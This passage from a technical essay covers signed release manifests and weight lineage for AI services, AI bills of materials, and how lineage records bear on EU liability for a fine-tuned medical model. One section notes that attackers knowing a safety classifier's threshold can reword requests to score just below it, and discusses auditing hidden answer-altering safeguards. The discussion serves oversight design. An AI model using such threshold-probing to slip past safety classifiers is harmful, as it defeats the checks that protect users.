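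The third fault had a longer history. Claude's token probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips could switch some operations to 32 bits. The most probable token sometimes differed between the two precisions, and it was then dropped. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is dropped, the server picks the second two times in three. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and deleted the workaround, believing they had removed the cause. This exposed another bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

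A weight lineage would not have revealed the second or third fault. The routing fault is less clear, because the postmortem doesn't state whether the long-context servers ran the same weights. If they ran a different checkpoint, a weight commitment attached to each answer would have exposed the misrouting.

Dated hashes of the serving software would have helped narrow the search, since Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes, but they would not have shown that the software was faulty. Attested hardware would have correctly reported which program was running, even if that program dropped tokens. An auditor who recomputed answers with a correct implementation would have had a better chance of finding the fault.

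### Binding the parts to the weights

A release manifest is a signed list of everything that makes up one version of a service. The company in the running example could commit to each component separately and combine the commitments in a Merkle tree with the root

M = root(C4, prompt, template, tokenizer, classifiers, sampling, steering, software, policies, previous M),

where each name stands for a commitment to that component. C4 is the same string that ends the weight lineage, so a reader can pass from one record to the other with an ordinary boundary check. The previous root fixes the order of releases. The company then signs M, enters it in a public log and attaches it to every answer, together with any settings the customer chose.

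The commitments must be hiding, because many settings are easy to guess. A temperature between 0 and 2 in steps of 0.01 has only 201 possible values. A classifier is a model with its own weights, so its entry should point to its own lineage. If it can send a request to another model, the manifest must also include that model's weight commitment.

A manifest compiled by hand can differ from the running service, as xAI's published prompts did, so the program that loads the components should calculate M itself. Without attested serving, only a signed claim links M to an answer. A proof of inference could strengthen that link by showing that the input began with the committed prompt, without revealing the prompt. The cryptographic tools for such a manifest exist, but nobody appears to have linked all these parts to a proved weight lineage.

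One set of weights may need several manifests. Anthropic serves Claude on three types of chip, each with its own software, and the TPU faults did not affect customers on other companies' platforms. The application around the model also needs an entry. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding tool and related products. The API was unaffected. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, a bug began deleting earlier reasoning from some sessions. On April 16, a new instruction limited the length of replies, which lowered performance by 3 percent in one later evaluation.

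InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's tests had missed the problems, partly because its employees used different builds from the public. Testers could have compared manifest roots to see that their build differed from the one customers had.

### What AI bills of materials record

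Software suppliers already publish component lists called bills of materials. SPDX (2024), an open standard for them, covers AI models and datasets as well as software. CycloneDX, another format from the security foundation OWASP, describes a model in an attached model card.

| Information | SPDX | CycloneDX | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | yes | yes | yes, with the file |
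| Identity | supplier, version, release time | supplier, version | a signature can confirm who wrote the record |
| Training | settings such as the learning rate | learning method, architecture, datasets | self-declared |
| Performance | metrics and decision thresholds | metrics | self-declared, unless the reader can repeat the test |
| Risk | autonomy, safety risk assessment | limitations, ethical considerations | self-declared |

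ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, which compares SPDX with Hugging Face's model cards, lists the supplier, version, purpose, download location and release time as required, and metrics and the safety risk assessment as optional. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* also require each AI package to have exactly one concluded licence, which is the licence the record's author believes applies.

An example record from SPDX AI gives a model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, as 0.4669192. The record's author enters this score as plain text, and the format does not check it. CycloneDX can name a component's ancestors, but those entries are the author's statements too.

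These formats describe the model better than its deployment. SPDX's *hyperparameter* field is for settings that developers fix before training, so temperature doesn't belong there. SPDX's AI profile also has no dedicated field for a system prompt, though a company could list the prompt as an ordinary file with its hash. A bill of materials could therefore contain much of a release manifest if the company added C4 and the missing components.

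### Parts that nobody can fix in advance

Suppose the company's support bot searches a product manual and the web. The company can commit to a new copy of the manual every night. It can't do this for the web, but it can commit to the search policy, including which sites the bot may use and how many results it reads. It can also log a hash of every page the bot retrieves. An auditor can later check a saved page against the log, but only the company vouches for where the page came from, as with websites used in reinforcement learning.

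The effect of a fixed prompt can depend on live content. According to xAI, one of the July instructions led Grok to match the tone of earlier posts in a thread, even when they contained hate speech. An investigator would have needed both the prompt and the thread to explain a reply.

For user memory, the company can commit to the rule for what the service keeps and make a separate hiding commitment to each user's stored text. If a user later asks for deletion, the company deletes the text and the random string, and the commitment left in the log reveals nothing about either. The rule alone doesn't show what the software did with the text. In the Claude Code fault of March 2026, the program was meant to clear old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, but it kept clearing it at every turn. A log of the inputs would have shown that text was missing, even though a hash of the written policy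 would have stayed correct.

A tool that another company operates can change suddenly while keeping the same name. The manifest can fix the tool's address, its description, and what the model may do with it, such as read a calendar but not send invitations. The operator can also sign the tool's responses.

### Does a full manifest help attackers?

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. An attacker who knows a classifier's threshold can reword a request until it scores just below it, exact software versions point to known vulnerabilities, and a prompt may contain trade secrets. These reasons are weakest for prompts, which users often extract anyway. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a since-deleted post, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", because he thought users should see what the company asks Grok to do.

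The Merkle tree allows a compromise in which the public sees M and the company opens individual entries to an auditor. The auditor can check the classifiers without seeing customers' memory settings, and the company can't show two auditors different thresholds for the same release. But the public has to rely on the auditor's signed claim about the contents.

The kinds of component and when each one changed should probably stay public. This information gives attackers little help, and without it a company could add steering without outsiders knowing there was something to audit.

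It is harder to say whether users should also know when a safeguard has altered their answer. In the original system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026) in *10th June 2026*, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models. It would modify prompts, steer the model or use small weight adapters, without notifying the user. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued that this would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms, and estimated that it would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison (2026) reports in *11th June 2026* that, after an outcry, Anthropic said, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and decided to make the safeguards visible.

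A manifest could have supported either policy. If it lists the safeguard as a conditional rule, every answer carries the same M whether or not the safeguard acted. The company can instead attach a notice to each altered answer. This lets an attacker test different wordings until the notice disappears, but it also lets an honest researcher discard a weakened answer. If the company keeps the interventions hidden, random audits will rarely find them. At 0.03 percent of traffic, an auditor would need about 10,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of including one. Sampling from the requests that the safeguard flagged would be more efficient, after checking with the committed classifier that the company's list of them is complete.

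## What can a verified lineage settle about who is responsible?

Suppose firm A trains a base model and publishes the weights, WA. Firm B fine-tunes them on medical texts and sells the result, WB, to firm C. C rounds each weight in WB to 4 bits and runs the rounded model, WC, as a health assistant under its own name. A user asks how much of a painkiller she can take, the assistant tells her ten times the safe dose, and she ends up in hospital.

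With a complete lineage record, a court could find out what each firm did to the weights, but the court would still have to work out why the model gave that answer and whether any of the three firms should have prevented it.

### What the record fixes

| Question | Can the record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did WB come from WA through B's declared procedure? | yes, with a proof of every step |
| Is WC the correct rounding of WB? | yes, with a proof of rounding |
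| Did WC produce this answer? | yes, if C logged the answer and can prove or attest it |
| Which firm carried out each stage? | only through signatures, since proofs carry no names |
| Did B's training cause the answer? | no, though tests on the checkpoints can help |
| Could B have foreseen it? | no |
| Did the firms test enough? | no |

If B only signed a statement about its fine-tuning, the link from WA to WB rests on B's word.

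Foreseeability depends on what B knew or should have known, and negligence depends on how B's conduct compares with that of a careful developer. The evidence for both is in emails, risk assessments and test reports. B can commit to these documents when it writes them, but somebody still has to read and judge them.

The record can also clear a firm. If the dangerous answer came from a model that doesn't descend from WA, A has a good defence.

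### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI model or system and put it on the market. It treats a general-purpose model, which others can build into many products, separately from the finished system. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the model's developer keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, and that the company that integrates the model takes on the duties for the system.

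C is therefore responsible for the health assistant. If the assistant counts as high-risk, C's duties include risk management, logging and human oversight. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one or gives another system a high-risk purpose.

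Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, B becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the generality, capabilities or systemic risk of A's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If B can't know or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

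Few fine-tuners will use a third as much compute as the original training did. If A trained 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7 × 10²³ operations, at the usual estimate of six per weight per token. Three passes over 200 million tokens of medical text would take B about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.004 percent of A's total. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

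Cursor may be one of the exceptions. Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base, which implies that Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. Whether Cursor has a provider's duties in the EU may therefore depend on a figure that outsiders couldn't check.

A modifier that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models. The threshold never applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that later training by that developer, or by someone acting on its behalf, always belongs to the same model. Two identical training runs can thus have different legal effects depending on the contract behind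 them, which can't be determined from the weights.

### Liability for a defective product

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires an injured person seeking compensation to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

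Software now counts as a product, even if C runs it on its own servers. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* points out that bad career advice from a chatbot would not be covered. Information by itself is not a product, so C might argue that the wrong dose was information rather than a fault in its software.

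If a court rejects that argument, C is liable as a manufacturer, and proving that it rounded the weights correctly doesn't help. B and A may be liable too if their models were defective components of C's product. The user can then claim the full amount from any liable firm, and whoever pays can seek a share from the others.

B might instead count as the manufacturer of a modified product. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk. This test doesn't depend on compute, so a few hours of fine-tuning that removed a model's safeguards could be a substantial modification despite being far below the AI Act's threshold. The test also makes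 A's risk assessment important evidence, so A should commit to it before releasing WA.

A modifier escapes liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product it didn't change. Kociok (2026), in *New German Product Liability Regime*, therefore calls thorough documentation of all modifications essential. This defence suits a car with a new engine and its original brakes. It suits a fully fine-tuned or rounded model less well, because both processes change nearly every weight. If B had trained only a low-rank adapter, it could prove that the base matrices stayed the same. But every answer depends on the base and the adapter together, so a court might not accept the base as a separate part.

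Another open question is whether A controlled B's modification. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorizes it or consents to it. If A did either, B is not liable as a modifier, and A can't defend itself by showing that the defect arose later through that modification. Recital 18 adds that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or not prohibiting it. A licence that expressly allows anyone to fine-tune WA goes further, and courts will have to decide whether it amounts to consent.

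Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law by early November 2026. That count omits Germany, which published its act on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says that an older model may also come under the new rules if someone substantially modifies it after the deadline.

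National law still governs negligence claims. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Italy later made its own rules, which since September 30 have allowed people harmed by an AI system to obtain evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq.

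### Why the changed stage may not be the faulty one

Suppose a model calculates its answer as g × d, where d is the dose it learned in pretraining, as a multiple of the safe dose, and g is 1 if it answers dosage questions and 0 if it declines them. A's model has learned the wrong dose, d = 10, but declines dosage questions, so g = 0. B's fine-tuning changes g to 1 and leaves d at 10.

| | Before fine-tuning, g = 0 | After fine-tuning, g = 1 |
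|---|---|---|
| A's base, d = 10 | declines | ten times the safe dose |
| Corrected base, d = 1 | declines | the safe dose |

The record would correctly show that the dangerous answer first appeared after B's stage, but the wrong dose came from A. Either firm could have prevented the harm, A by correcting d or B by leaving g at 0. B can argue that a medical model is supposed to answer medical questions, and A can argue that it never offered WA for medical use. No proof about weights can settle that dispute, because it is about what each firm should have expected of the other.

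C's rounding can play the same role as B's fine-tuning, since a model can behave well until someone honestly quantizes it.

### Testing each committed checkpoint

An expert can narrow down who is responsible by giving WA, WB and WC the same prompts. The firms committed to these checkpoints before the accident, so they can't substitute cleaner versions or versions tuned to the expert's prompts.

Suppose the expert collects 1,000 answers from each checkpoint and finds dangerous doses in 2 from WA, 30 from WB and 34 from WC. The rise from 2 to 30 is about five times the typical chance variation, so fine-tuning almost certainly made the problem worse. The further rise to 34 could easily be chance. The expert would need about 30,000 answers from each of WB and WC to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true increase from 3.0 to 3.4 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

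These tests have to reproduce C's instructions, filters and sampling settings, which are outside the weights. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is also awkward because a base model continues text and may not answer questions. A low count for WA could mean only that the base model rarely gave a dose.

Even a clear jump between two checkpoints doesn't separate the two causes in the g × d example. To separate them, the expert has to fill in the bottom row of the table by correcting WA and repeating B's fine-tuning from there. With a record that fixes B's data, settings and seed, the expert can do this and can also repeat the stage without a suspicious part of the data. These reruns show what would have happened under changed conditions, which is much closer to legal causation than a list of stages.

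B could also log its own test results before release. A record of thorough testing on dosage questions would support B's claim that it took care. But if the tests had gone badly, the log would show that B knew of the danger, so a firm's lawyers may prefer that it not keep one.

### Should responsibility follow the record?

Using lineage to allocate duties is appealing because it can put each duty on the firm able to carry it out. Only A can change how WA was pretrained, and only B can check its own secret medical data. Without a record, a regulator may pursue C because it is the visible company, or accept each firm's claim that the trouble started elsewhere. A record also protects a careful modifier such as B, which can prove that it started from A's published weights and followed its own declared procedure, so A can't later claim that B worked from a tampered copy.

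But A could also use the same record against B. It could publish a model with many hidden weaknesses, commit to its weights and benchmark results, and blame the next firm's stage whenever something goes wrong. Large developers also write the licences, so A could require fine-tuners to cover any damages it has to pay. The directive limits these tactics only where they would affect the user. No contract can reduce her claim, and another party's involvement doesn't reduce a liable firm's responsibility to her.

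The user also doesn't need the lineage to win, because C has to pay if the assistant was defective, whichever stage introduced the defect. The record is therefore more useful afterwards, when the three firms divide the compensation among themselves. Requiring the user to reconstruct the lineage first would add a burden that the directive doesn't impose.

Expecting proofs could put small developers at a disadvantage. At $2 per GPU-hour, VeriLoRA's 29 days of proving for 10,000 texts would cost about $1,400, which B could probably afford. But that covers only a small adapter, and no one has yet measured a proof of full fine-tuning for a model this size. If buyers or insurers treated a missing proof as a sign of carelessness, B would have to give up its preferred training method or lose business to firms that can afford to build their own proof system.

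B could reduce the cost by committing to everything during training and generating the proof only if somebody sues. It would then have to keep the weights, data and random numbers for at least ten years, the normal limit for claims, and up to 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly.

The directive gives small firms and open-source developers some relief. A small software company and the firm that integrates its product can agree that the firm won't pass damages on to the company, though the user can still sue both. Software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity is fully exempt. If A were a group of volunteers, B and C could prove beyond doubt that the wrong dose came from WA and still have to pay all the damages themselves.

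Regulators may reasonably prefer inspecting a firm's documents to relying on cryptographic proofs. A proof covers only the question its designers chose, while an inspector with the files can ask new ones, such as why B ignored a warning from its own doctors. Documents can also show the reasons for a decision. Firms can alter documents or produce them selectively, but dated commitments make this harder. The two approaches work well together if B commits to its files at the time and opens them to an inspector later.

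### Secrets and disclosure

B can prove that training WA on committed data produced WB, without revealing the data or WB. B can also prove how WB answered the expert's questions. C, which already has WB, can prove that it rounded WB to get WC and show that WC gave the disputed answer, without giving the user the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof probably won't satisfy a court that orders disclosure. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask for relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't hand it over, the court presumes that the product was defective. A defendant that offered only a proof about its training data would take a considerable risk. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. They must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty proving it. Eversheds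 Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive".

The German act shows how disclosure could work along a chain of firms. At a hearing on the draft, industry objected that it didn't protect trade secrets, and consumer advocates objected that it didn't cover third parties (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). The final text addresses both complaints. A&O Shearman explains that a user who sues only C can now ask the court to order disclosure from suppliers such as A and B. An independent expert can assess source code or training data in a separate procedure, and the other parties can at first follow it only through their lawyers. This also keeps manufacturers sued together from learning each other's secrets.

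Third parties in Germany may still refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective. A proof would be most useful here, because it would let A confirm a fact about its training that A would otherwise withhold.

No single organization has to hold the whole record. A public log can store the commitments, and each firm can keep the files and random numbers that open them. But if B goes bankrupt and deletes its files, no one can learn from the commitments what the files contained. B should deposit an encrypted copy with an independent custodian, who releases it only to a court or regulator. A court-appointed expert could check the proofs, or a regulator could check them in advance, as Balan and colleagues recommend for models whose architecture is secret.

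The directive doesn't require cryptographic proofs of training or oblige courts to accept them. National law sets the standard of proof, so judges would have to decide how much weight a cryptographic proof deserves, probably with an expert's help. In 2025, Balan and colleagues found draft standards for zero-knowledge proofs but none that was widely adopted, and no common way to distribute the proofs outside particular ecosystems such as certain blockchains. Until that changes, C's purchase contract with B could specify which stages B must prove, which proof system B must use, who checks the proofs and how long B keeps the files.
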